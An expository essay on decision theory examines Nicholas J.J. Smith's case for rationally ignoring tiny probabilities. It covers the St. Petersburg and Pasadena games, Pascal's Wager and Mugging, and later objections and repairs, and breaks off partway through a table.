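# Nicholas J.J. Smith's case for rationally ignoring tiny probabilities

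## Expected utility and the gambles that make trouble for it

Nicholas J.J. Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, argued in "Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?" (*Mind*, 2014) that a rational person may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes when making a decision. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know what her choice will bring about, and in the standard theory every possible outcome counts, however unlikely. Smith departs from the standard theory because of a family of gambles, some of them three centuries old, to which that theory assigns an infinite value or no value at all.

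### Probability, utility and expected utility

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely an outcome is, or how confident the agent is that it will occur. A utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is by the agent's lights. To find the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give a small example. A coin toss pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails, and the agent values every dollar equally. Taking the bet has an expected utility of

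(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5

Declining the bet has an expected utility of 0, so an agent who maximizes expected utility takes it. Decision theorists call an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities a lottery, gamble or prospect.

Two arguments for the rule appear in Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an Oxford thesis on the problem. One appeals to the long run: over many plays of the same gamble, the average gain per play will very probably lie close to the expected utility. The other starts from four axioms about preference:

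- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion keeps the preference.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.

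John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who obeys all four axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. The long-run argument for doing so gives little help with very small chances, so the case for maximizing expected utility rests mostly on the axioms. Kosonen points out that if a prize has one chance in a googolplex of turning up, an agent who repeatedly pays for that chance will almost certainly end up worse off, however long she continues.

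### The St. Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, devised the first version of the game in 1713, using a die. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728, and Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli made the game famous with a 1738 paper in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy. In the modern form, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins $2^n, so the prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, and $8 on the third.

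The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n. Each outcome therefore adds (1/2^n) × 2^n = 1 to the expected value, and since the number of tosses has no limit, the total is the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …. An agent who maximizes expected money should pay any finite sum to play once. Yet she will win $2 half the time and no more than $4 three-quarters of the time. Cramer and Nicolaus Bernoulli agreed that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins.

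Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both answered that an extra coin matters less to someone who already has many. Cramer let the utility of money grow as its square root, and Daniel let it grow as its logarithm. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, reports what each formula implies for the original game, whose prizes started at one coin instead of two. The game is worth about 2.9 coins under Cramer's formula. Under Daniel's, it is worth two ducats to a player who owns nothing and about six to a player who owns 1,000.

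These prices look sensible, but they depend on the prize schedule. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger noticed that the prizes could grow faster. If utility is the logarithm of money and the prize for a first heads on toss n is e^(2^n), the utility of that prize is 2^n, and every term is 1 again. Suitable prizes have the same effect for any utility function with no upper limit. Modern writers state the prizes directly in utility, so a first heads on toss n brings something worth 2^n units to the player, which could be extra days of happy life instead of money. These figures already account for diminishing returns, so diminishing returns cannot lower them further.

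The philosopher Richard Jeffrey refused to take the game seriously and called anyone who offers it a liar, since no bank could cover the prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* records a reply by Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson. Even if an agent thinks the offer is almost certainly a lie, it has infinite expected utility as long as she gives any probability above zero to its being honest, because a positive number times infinity is still infinity.

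### The Pasadena and Altadena games

Harris Nover and Hájek published a worse case in 2004. In the Pasadena game, a coin is again tossed until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. The Altadena game gives her one unit more than the Pasadena game for every outcome.

| First heads on toss | Probability | St. Petersburg prize | Pasadena payoff | Pasadena payoff × probability | Altadena payoff |
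|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | −2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | +8/3 | +1/3 | +11/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | −4 | −1/4 | −3 |

The expected utility of the Pasadena game ought to be the sum of the fifth column, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which mathematicians call the alternating harmonic series. Added in that order it comes to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Now add the same terms in another order, taking two negative terms after each positive one:

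1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Combining the positive term in each group of three with the first negative term after it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series. The total has dropped to about 0.35, even though the terms are all the same. Bernhard Riemann proved the general result that reordering the terms of a series like this can bring the total to any number, or make it grow or fall without limit. This is possible because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity.

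Expected utility is a sum over outcomes and their probabilities, and its definition doesn't specify an order for adding them. Nover and Hájek use a story to argue against treating the order of the tosses as the natural one. The organizers write the payoff for each outcome on its own card, drop the stack and pick the cards up in a different order. The player still faces the same game, because the cards list the same payoffs for the same outcomes.

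Expected utility theory gives the Pasadena game no value, and it also cannot rank it against the Altadena game, which pays more in every possible case. By dominance (an option at least as good in every state, and better in some, is the better option), anyone should prefer Altadena. But the Altadena sum also depends on the order of addition, so neither game has an expected utility, and an agent who goes by expected utility alone has no values to compare.

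Mark Colyvan proposed a partial solution, which is to compare two options state by state and weight the differences by their probabilities. Altadena is then better than Pasadena by exactly 1. But this method still doesn't give Pasadena a value on its own, because comparing the game with not playing produces the same series, whose sum depends on the order of its terms. Kenny Easwaran defended 0.69 as the value because a player who fixes a large enough number of plays in advance can be nearly certain of an average close to it. This is some reason to favour 0.69, but it concerns long runs of plays, and the puzzle is about a single play.

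### Pascal's Wager, Pascal's Mugging and fanaticism

Small chances cause trouble even without an endless series of tosses. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that one should wager on God. In the modern reconstruction, salvation has infinite utility, every other outcome has finite utility, and the agent gives God's existence some positive probability p. Wagering on God then has infinite expected utility, however small p is, while not wagering has only finite expected utility.

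Pascal's Mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009, uses only finite numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger keeping this promise. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, and the contents of the wallet are worth one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

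Philosophers call the general pattern fanaticism, the view that for any probability p above zory and any finite utility u, some finite utility U is large enough that a chance p of U, with nothing otherwise, is better than u for certain. If utilities have no upper limit, expected utility theory entails fanaticism, because any U greater than u/p is large enough. Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an example with charitable donations. One donation saves a life for certain, and another has a 10^−26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so someone who maximizes expected utility chooses it and lets the one person die.

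Most people recoil from this, but there is a serious argument for it, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present as a story. The devil visits someone with one year left to live and offers her ten happy years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. She accepts. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each gamble looks better than the last. After 50,000 trades she has less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life, and she soon dies. To reject fanaticism, she must either say that at some step no gain in years, however large, could make up for a tiny loss of probability, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

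Fanatics also face a money pump, devised by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, in which a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, leaves her with a sure loss. She starts with a ticket that pays one unit more than an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket in every outcome. Once she learns her winnings, which must be finite, she will pay $100 to swap them for an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket, because she values that ticket more than any finite prize. She foresees this and pays $50 in advance to rule out the swap, although she could have kept her first ticket for free.

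### Bounded utility and its cost

The main alternative to ignoring small chances is to put a ceiling on utility, so that no outcome has a utility above some number M. A chance p of even the best possible outcome is then worth at most p × M, which falls below the value of any given modest good once p is small enough, so fanaticism is false. The ceiling also rules out the St. Petersburg and Pasadena games, because their payoffs, stated in utility, eventually exceed any ceiling.

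When the usual axioms of decision theory cover lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, they imply that utility has a ceiling. Suppose it has none, so that a St. Petersburg ticket is better than any finite prize. Then a gamble that gives any chance of the ticket, however small, and otherwise pays $1 is better than $2. That violates Continuity, which requires some gamble of this kind to be worse than $2.

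An ethical objection to a ceiling on utility is that additional happy lives must count for less and less as their number grows. Suppose that saving some large number of people already reaches 99.99 percent of the maximum. Saving them for certain is then better than a 99.9 percent chance of saving any larger number, even a trillion times as many. Kosonen adds a case with a coin toss. One option brings a great many happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The other brings vastly more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. Near the ceiling, the extra lives add almost nothing, so the extra headache can make the second option worse. A defender can raise the ceiling until such cases become remote, but if the ceiling is very high, the mugger's offer can again be worth taking.

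### The old proposal to ignore small chances

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who never accepted that his puzzle was about the utility of money, proposed instead that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they carry a very great expectation. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* dates the proposal to 1714 and notes that Bradley Monton, a recent defender of such a rule, calls it Nicolausian discounting in his honour. In later letters Nicolaus treated probabilities of 1/64 or less as zero. The prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 coins then each add half a coin to the game's value and rarer prizes add nothing, so the game is worth two and a half coins. Neugebauer shows that Nicolaus openly acknowledged the rule's weak point, which is that no one can fix exactly where a probability becomes null, and there is hardly more reason to count 1/100 as zero than 1/99.

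The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon used observation to decide when a probability is small enough to ignore. His 1777 essay is available in English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca 2010). Buffon reasoned that people fear death more than anything else, yet a healthy man of 56 does not worry that he will die within the next 24 hours, even though the odds against it in mortality tables are only 10,189 to 1. If that chance of death does not move him, no lesser hope or fear at the same probability should. Buffon concluded that anyone should treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. By this rule, a man who holds one ticket in a lottery with a single prize and ten thousand blanks has no reason to hope.

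Buffon considered the objection that people sometimes take precautions against sudden death. For example, a man who accepts a large deposit from a friend makes a written record of it the same day. Buffon replied that the man acts from honesty towards the owner, not from fear of dying. This reply seems weak. The record protects the owner largely because the man might die before returning the money, so an honest trustee does take that small chance into account.

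Daniel Bernoulli wrote to Buffon in 1762 that he approved of the method, but that people who are already ill do not share this absence of fear, and that the principle supported a threshold of 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. Buffon granted that the mortality tables mix the sick with the healthy, so a healthy man's risk may be a little below 1 in 10,000, but he saw little need to go as low as Bernoulli's figure. The threshold associated with the mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet is 1 in 144,768, more than two thousand times smaller than Nicolaus Bernoulli's. It is not entirely clear that Condorcet supported ignoring small probabilities. Kosonen lists him among the proponents, but Neugebauer reports that in 1785 he objected to setting small probabilities equal to zero.

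Using a single threshold for all occasions is also a problem when the possibilities are finely divided. A shuffled pack of 52 cards can come out in about 8 × 10^67 orders, each with a probability far below any proposed threshold. Someone who ignored every outcome below the threshold would ignore all of these orders, even though one of them is certain to occur.

Even a threshold that everyone accepted would still need to be justified. Buffon wrote that a chance below 1 in 10,000 "must be, and it is in fact for us, absolutely zero", as though the second claim supported the first. Men of 56 may give no thought to dying today, but that does not show that they are right, just as the popularity of lotteries does not show that the tickets are worth their price. Buffon would need the extra premise that people's everyday reactions to risk are rational, and he was not entitled to assume it, since he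 himself thought gamblers irrational. In 2014, Smith instead defended ignoring small probabilities by appealing to how much precision a norm of rationality can demand.

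## Smith's argument that small enough probabilities may be ignored

In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Smith defends a principle about small probabilities and uses it to build a decision method that gives the Pasadena game a finite value.

### The principle

Smith calls his principle rationally negligible probabilities, or RNP. For every agent, every decision problem she faces and every lottery in that problem, there is a threshold ε greater than zero. She can ignore the outcomes of that lottery with a probability below ε and still reach a fully rational decision.

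RNP concerns decisions, not beliefs. Hájek and Jackson place it in the spirit of Cournot's Principle, according to which an event of small probability will not happen. But an agent who relies on RNP can still believe that a coin has one chance in 1,024 of landing heads for the first time on toss 10, while ignoring that possibility when she decides what to do.

Under Smith's principle, each lottery has a threshold, but the same threshold need not suit all lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Smith needs this weaker claim. If a single threshold applied to all cases, an agent could ignore half a million separate events with a one-in-a-million chance each, although one of them may well happen. The shuffled pack of cards is an extreme case, because any ordinary threshold would exclude every possible order. Smith can answer that the threshold for this lottery is below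 1 in 8 × 10^67, so every order counts.

This answer makes RNP weaker than it first appears. A lottery with finitely many outcomes always has a least likely one, and any ε below that outcome's probability satisfies the principle. RNP alone therefore never justifies ignoring an outcome of a finite lottery, and Smith allows that his threshold may not apply to finite lotteries.

The principle is guaranteed to make a difference only when infinitely many outcomes have some positive probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/ε outcomes can have a probability of ε or more. If the threshold ε is 1/1,000, at most a thousand outcomes remain. Any threshold above zero therefore turns an infinite lottery into a finite one, and a finite lottery with finite payoffs always has an expected utility.

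### The argument from tolerance

Smith's argument for RNP has three premises:

1. A practical norm cannot require infinite precision. In any context there is some finite tolerance, and whoever stays within it satisfies the norm.
2. Decision theory includes a norm to ignore outcomes whose probability is zero.
3. This norm mentions a specific value, so it is the kind of norm to which a tolerance applies.

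Because probabilities cannot be negative, the tolerance around zero runs only upward, from zero to ε. Smith concludes that in any context there is some positive ε such that an agent who ignores outcomes with probabilities below ε counts as having obeyed the norm.

Smith thinks that the difference between a probability of zero and a sufficiently small one "never matters" in a real decision. He thinks it is like a tiny error in the length of a metal rod ordered to be one metre long. No workshop can cut a rod to exactly one metre, and nobody expects it to. A rod that is a tenth of a millimetre too long meets the order if the machine it is for will run just as well.

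The first premise is plausible for rods, but the other two need more defence. In expected utility theory, the agent multiplies each utility by its probability. Any finite utility multiplied by zero is zero, so she ignores outcomes of probability zero without following a separate instruction to do so. If ignoring them is only a consequence of the multiplication, then a tolerance ought to apply to the product, which depends on utility as well as probability. An error of one in a million in the probability of winning a dollar hardly changes the product, while the same error in the probability of a nuclear war changes it a great deal.

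### Truncation

Smith calls his decision method Truncation. The agent removes the outcomes with probabilities below her threshold and evaluates the lottery that remains. The remaining probabilities would then add up to less than 1, so Smith has her conditionalize on the supposition that one of the remaining outcomes occurs. She does this by dividing each remaining probability by their total, which raises them all in the same proportion.

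Suppose ε is 1/1,000 and the game is St. Petersburg. A first heads on toss 9 has a probability of 1/512, which is above the threshold, and a first heads on toss 10 has a probability of 1/1,024, which is below it. Only tosses 1 to 9 count. Their probabilities add up to 511/512, so the agent divides by that number:

St. Petersburg: 9 ÷ (511/512) ≈ 9.02

Pasadena: (1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7 − 1/8 + 1/9) ÷ (511/512) ≈ 0.747

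Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena for every outcome, so its truncated value is 1.747. Because the truncated sums are finite, the order in which the agent adds the terms no longer matters. If the organizers drop the payoff cards and pick them up in a different order, she still calculates 0.747 for Pasadena.

Other thresholds give other values:

| Threshold ε | Tosses that count | St. Petersburg | Pasadena | Altadena |
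|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 to 3 | 3.43 | 0.952 | 1.952 |
| 1/100 | 1 to 6 | 6.10 | 0.626 | 1.626 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 to 9 | 9.02 | 0.747 | 1.747 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 to 13 | 13.00 | 0.730 | 1.730 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 to 19 | 19.00 | 0.719 | 1.719 |

The value of the St. Petersburg game rises by about one unit each time the threshold halves, without limit. The value of the Pasadena game instead moves above and below 0.69 by smaller and smaller amounts. Easwaran defended this figure by appeal to long runs of plays, but truncation approaches it for a single play. This is because the game is most likely to end on the earliest tosses, so lowering the threshold adds the terms in the order of the tosses. Nover and Hájek objected that this order was arbitrary. Truncation gives a reason for it by ordering the terms by their probabilities, which are part of the gamble's description, unlike the sequence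 of the cards.

The agent also has to cut two games off at the same toss to rank them reliably. Suppose a third game pays 0.1 more than Pasadena for every outcome. It is worth about 0.726 with a threshold of 1/100, while Pasadena is worth 0.747 with a threshold of 1/1,000. An agent who used both thresholds in one decision would choose Pasadena, which is certain to pay less. RNP allows each lottery its own threshold, so it needs a further condition to exclude this.

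Truncation keeps the agent from valuing the game at infinity, but it doesn't guarantee a price that most people would find sensible. If the prize for a first heads on toss n is 4^n instead of 2^n, the game is worth 1,024 with a threshold of 1/1,000 and 1,048,576 with a threshold of one in a million.

The same faster-growing prizes cause trouble for Lara Buchak's theory, which lets an agent give less weight to improbable gains. For example, an agent who squares the probability gives a one-in-eight chance of an extra $8 a weight of 1/64 instead of 1/8. This makes the value of the ordinary St. Petersburg game finite, but prizes of 4^n make it infinite again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Buchak is also committed to RNP, because she too needs some probability to be so small that it makes no difference to the gamble's value.

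### Evaluative compositionality

The title of Smith's article refers to evaluative compositionality, which most decision theorists take for granted. According to this thesis, a gamble's value to an ideally rational agent depends only on the values of its outcomes and their probabilities. If two gambles offer equally good outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent must value them equally, whether the gambles depend on coins, dice or the weather.

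Truncation violates this thesis because it makes value depend on the agent's threshold as well as on outcomes and probabilities. The Pasadena game has the same outcomes and probabilities for everyone, yet it is worth 0.626 to an agent whose threshold is 1/100 and 0.747 to one whose threshold is 1/1,000. Smith accepts this but calls the violation limited. By contrast, he says, the simple response to the game that he considers first would violate the thesis wholesale, which is partly why he rejects it.

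The word "limited" is accurate for the Pasadena game. Any threshold of 1/4 or lower gives the game a value between 0.62 and 0.96, so the value still depends mostly on the outcomes and probabilities. In a finite lottery, truncation agrees exactly with expected utility once the threshold is below the probability of the least likely outcome. The word is less accurate for the St. Petersburg game, whose value can be 3.43, 19 or a million depending on the threshold, and the game's outcomes and probabilities do nothing to narrow this range.

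In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Christopher Meacham defends a closely related principle called Stochastic Equivalence. According to this principle, if two acts offer the same utilities with the same probabilities, rationality must permit both or neither. Meacham compares the principle to a "Moorean fact", a claim so obvious that it is more credible than any argument against it. Someone who cares only about money has reason to ask how much an act might bring her and how likely each amount is. It is hard to see why anything else about the act should affect her choice.

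Hájek described a case in which Smith's view violates Stochastic Equivalence, and others are easy to construct. With a threshold of 1/1,000, a 1/800 chance of 1,000 units is worth 1.25 units. If a coin toss decides whether the prize comes in a red box or a blue one, each color has a probability of 1/1,600. An agent who treats the boxes as separate outcomes will ignore both, since each falls below the threshold, and value the gamble at nothing.

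She could avoid this by treating equally good outcomes as one outcome. But suppose the blue box contains 1,000.01 units. The two prizes are no longer equally good, so she again ignores both and values the gamble at zero, although it is slightly better than the one she valued at 1.25. This violates Stochastic Dominance, a second principle that Meacham defends. It forbids choosing an act if another available act is at least as likely to reach each level of utility and more likely to reach at least one.

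These principles also have an unwelcome consequence. In Meacham's version of the St. Petersburg game, the prizes are 1, 2, 4 and so on, and after the game the player can toss another coin for double her winnings or nothing. The extra toss leaves the chance of every prize from 2 upwards unchanged, but it turns her 1/2 chance of winning 1 into a 1/2 chance of winning nothing. Stochastic Dominance therefore requires her to refuse the toss, even though a double-or-nothing bet at even odds seems fair whatever the stake. Partly because of cases like this, Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne reject both principles, while Meacham keeps them and concludes that such bets are guaranteed to be fair only in finite cases.

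Smith also rejects Stochastic Equivalence and Stochastic Dominance, but according to Meacham he does so because they conflict with his own proposal. Truncation doesn't make the extra toss a fair bet either. With a threshold of 1/1,000, the game is worth about 4.51 without the toss and about 4.01 with it, because the additional coin lowers the probability of one more prize below the threshold. Smith therefore gives up both principles but still faces the odd verdict that counts most against them.

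### Ideal agents and high stakes

Hájek replied to Smith in the same issue of *Mind*. His criticisms raise the questions of whether practical norms have a tolerance at all and how idealized decision theory should be. Decision theorists usually describe an ideally rational agent, who makes no arithmetic mistakes and never runs out of time. A workshop is allowed a tolerance because its saws are imperfect, but an ideal agent has no such imperfections to justify one, and evaluative compositionality is itself a thesis about ideal agents.

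Anyone who understands the rules of these games can also work out the exact probability that the first heads comes on toss n, which is 1/2^n. Smith could reply that his claim is about what a norm may demand, not what people can do, so a demand for infinite precision would be unreasonable even when someone could meet it. But he would then have to explain why without appealing to imperfect saws.

High stakes cause a further difficulty. Suppose a headache pill kills one user in 2,000. An agent with a threshold of 1/1,000 would ignore the risk of death and take the pill. Smith can avoid this verdict because he lets the threshold vary with context, and a risk of death calls for a lower one. Engineers also use a lower threshold when they order aircraft parts.

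In the St. Petersburg game, however, lowering the threshold doesn't make the omission any less serious. With a threshold of 1/1,000 the agent leaves out the terms from toss 10 onwards, and with a threshold of one in a million she leaves out those from toss 20 onwards. In both cases the omitted terms add up to infinity. If a tolerance is acceptable only when the error it allows is unimportant, no threshold above zero is acceptable in this game. Smith has to say that an agent may stop at some level of precision however much utility that leaves out. That is close to the conclusion he set out to prove, and examples such as the rod don't support it, because their errors are small in every respect that matters.

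### Permission and requirement

Smith claims that an agent *need not* consider outcomes below the threshold, but not that she must ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves the original complaint about the St. Petersburg game unanswered. An agent who considers every outcome and pays a fortune for one play does not violate RNP.

An agent who does use a threshold can also pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game. If she may ignore outcomes with probabilities below 1/1,000, she may instead ignore only those with probabilities below one in a million, or below 1/2^1,000,000. With the last threshold, the game is worth a million units to her. RNP therefore permits her to value the game at about 9, but it also permits any of the higher values.

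To rule out the high prices, Smith would have to show that rationality requires people to ignore small probabilities, as Bradley Monton later argued. The argument from tolerance cannot show this, because a tolerance permits a rod slightly longer than one metre but doesn't rule out a rod of exactly one metre. Forbidding an agent to use exact probabilities is especially hard to justify in a game where she knows them all.

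The permission is more useful for the Pasadena game, which is Smith's main concern. Expected utility theory doesn't assign that game a value, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to pay half a unit to play. If truncation is permissible, she has at least one rational way to decide, and with a threshold of 1/1,000 she should pay. An agent who insists on counting every outcome still needs a theory other than RNP, such as Easwaran's.

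### Pascal's Wager

Smith presents his solution as an answer to the Pasadena game and its relatives, and his article's abstract doesn't mention Pascal's Wager. Hájek and Jackson apply RNP to the Wager. They treat wagering on God as a lottery and reason that an agent may treat a sufficiently small probability of God's existence as zero. If she does, she leaves salvation out of the calculation and compares wagering with not wagering only on the supposition that God does not exist. She may then decline to wager if religious observance would make her any worse off.

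This helps only an agent whose credence in God (her degree of confidence that God exists) is below her threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/1,000. An atheist with a credence of one in a million can ignore the possibility of salvation, but a doubter with a credence of 1/50 cannot, so wagering still has infinite expected utility for her. Hájek and Jackson make the same point about people who think that God probably doesn't exist but do not find the idea far-fetched, who are the people Pascal hoped to persuade.

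Even the atheist needs more than RNP to dismiss Pascal's Wager. The Wager is a finite lottery with only two relevant possibilities, that God exists and that God does not. A threshold of one in two million would therefore satisfy RNP, and her credence of one in a million that God exists is above that. She needs a separate reason to think that her threshold in this decision is higher than her credence. The argument from tolerance might give her one if it fixed the size of the tolerance, but Smith argues only that some tolerance exists. Pascal's Mugging, which involves a single improbable promise, raises the same problem.

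Hájek and Jackson also report a case from Patrick Kaczmarek that casts doubt on whether a probability's size alone determines whether it may be ignored. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and she will release it if someone gives her a wallet and it then snows in Los Angeles the following week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, yet handing over the wallet seems more reasonable than giving it to Pascal's mugger. Lowering the threshold enough to count the chance of snow might also require the agent to count the mugger's promise.

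## Objections from Isaacs and others, and attempts to repair the rule

Risks that may each seem small enough to ignore can add up to a large one. If someone takes a one-in-a-million chance of death a million times, and the risks are independent, her probability of surviving is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so her chance of dying is about 63%.

### Isaacs's objection and Nicholas Smith's reply

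Yoaav Isaacs criticized Nicholas Smith's view in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (*Mind*, 2016). He combines Smith's principle of rationally negligible probabilities (RNP) with Weak Consistency, another principle Smith accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaacs shows that the two together lead an agent to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

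RNP lets the threshold vary from one lottery to the next, so an agent who faces a small risk of death can always set her threshold below it. An argument that she will act recklessly therefore has to limit this freedom. A simplified version of the problem replaces Weak Consistency with a plainer condition, that she must use the same threshold whenever she faces the same choice again:

1. A machine pays a hundred-millionth of a cent for each press of a button, and each press has a one-in-a-million chance of killing her.
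2. Her threshold is 1 in 500,000, so she ignores the risk and presses the button for the money.
3. If she survives, she faces the same choice with the same threshold, so she presses again.
4. By the time the machine has offered her seven million presses, the chance that she is dead is 99.9%. At best she has earned less than a tenth of a cent.

Adding presses and shrinking the payments can make her death arbitrarily close to certain and her reward arbitrarily small. An agent who maximized expected utility would refuse the first press unless she valued her life at less than a hundredth of a cent.

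Smith replied to Isaacs later that year in *Infinite Decisions and Rationally Negligible Probabilities*. As Kosonen reports, he argues that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together, and Bradley Monton gives the same answer. An agent who treats all the presses as one decision sees that seven million of them would almost certainly kill her. With a threshold of 1 in 500,000, she can plan to press twice, because the combined risk is just below the threshold, but not three times.

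This reply answers the simplest version of the objection, in which the agent knows that more presses of the button will follow. If the machine's owner instead tells her each time that the offer is the last, she has no series to evaluate. Smith also needs a rule for which choices to group together. Over a lifetime people take many small risks that have little in common, such as driving to a shop, swimming in the sea and eating wild mushrooms. If an agent groups only similar choices, these risks can still add up to a large one that she never considers, but if she groups all her choices, the total risk of death is so large that she can ignore hardly any part of it.

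### Monton's requirement and the choice of a threshold

Smith permits agents to ignore small probabilities, while Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that they should, however much is at stake. His reason is that people who maximize expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly and very probably end up "poor and on death's door". Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes one of Monton's cases. Someone with 1,000 days left to live can stake 999 of them on a St. Petersburg game that pays in days of life and stops after 999 tosses. The expected payoff is 999 days, but she has a seven in eight chance of being left with less than ten days to live.

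Monton thinks each person may set her own threshold. His own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails 51 times in a row. With this threshold only the first 50 tosses count, so the game is worth about 50 days instead of 999. That is a great improvement, but 50 days is still a lot to give up for a game with a 31 in 32 chance of returning 32 days or fewer.

Monton's threshold also deals with Pascal's mugger if the victim thinks the probability that the mugger will keep his promise is one in 10 quadrillion, as in Bostrom's dialogue. But a slightly more trusting victim, who puts it at one in a quadrillion, has to count the promise, and the mugger can then raise the promised reward until its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet. Any fixed threshold allows fanatical choices when the probabilities are just above it.

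Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that every theory of the value of gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: this is their name for fanaticism.
- Timidity: for any percentage reduction in probability, however small, there is some gamble that no increase in the prize could improve if the chance of winning fell by that percentage.
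- Non-transitivity: in some cases A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

A theory with a threshold avoids recklessness by being timid, but this may help little with the devil's offers from the first section, each of which cuts the probability by 0.1%. An agent with Monton's threshold accepts about 35,000 trades before the probability falls below 1 in 2 quadrillion. She refuses the next trade no matter how many years it adds, but by then she is almost certain to die. Even with a threshold of 1%, she would make about 4,600 trades and hold a ticket that fails 99% of the time.

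One possible remedy is to give probabilities just above the threshold less weight, but not zero. Kosonen replies that this makes the jump at the threshold smaller for a given prize, but that a large enough prize can make up for the reduced weight.

Raising the threshold creates another problem, because the agent then ignores differences between risks that clearly matter. Barrington gives the example of a doctor who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Adding a chemical turns the dose pink and raises the risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. Both risks are below the doctor's threshold, so she is indifferent between the doses. She could use the ignored risks to break ties and choose the ordinary dose. But if the pink dose were a cent cheaper, the two would no longer be tied, and she would choose the pink one.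 Monton's much lower threshold avoids this case, since both risks are far above it, but a low threshold also leaves the agent more exposed to the mugger and the devil.

### The description of outcomes and violations of dominance

Smith's truncation, the simplest form of probability discounting, gives verdicts that depend on how finely the agent divides the outcomes, as in the case of the red and blue boxes. Barrington illustrates this with two military commanders who want to test identical missiles. They may not risk killing civilians, but they ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If the first commander's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he must cancel the test. If the second commander's missile goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each of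 these outcomes has a probability of only 0.2%, so she ignores both and fires.

Kosonen considers a rule that counts equally good outcomes as one, but it doesn't help here, because 101 deaths are worse than 99. The second commander also can't solve the problem by lowering her threshold whenever there are many outcomes. Barrington adds a third commander, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of going astray, which is low enough for him to ignore, so he may fire it. Suppose a successful test also wins him one of a thousand different prizes, all equally likely. Each successful outcome then has a probability of about 0.1%, so he must lower the threshold below that to have any outcomes left to consider. The lower threshold makes him count the chance of killing civilians, so he has to cancel a test that he could have carried out if there were no prize.

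Simple discounting also violates dominance. If one option pays $1,000,000 in a state with a negligible probability and nothing otherwise, simple discounting makes it exactly as good as an option that never pays anything. Monton proposes adding dominance as a separate rule. Another repair, which Kosonen calls lexical discounting, is to compare tied options by their ordinary expected utility. This gives the right answer about the $1,000,000, but Kosonen shows that it fails elsewhere. Suppose the threshold is 3%, the utility of money equals the amount, and two options pay as follows:

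| State | Probability | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | 1% | $10 | $100 |
| 3 | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | 49% | $0 | $0 |

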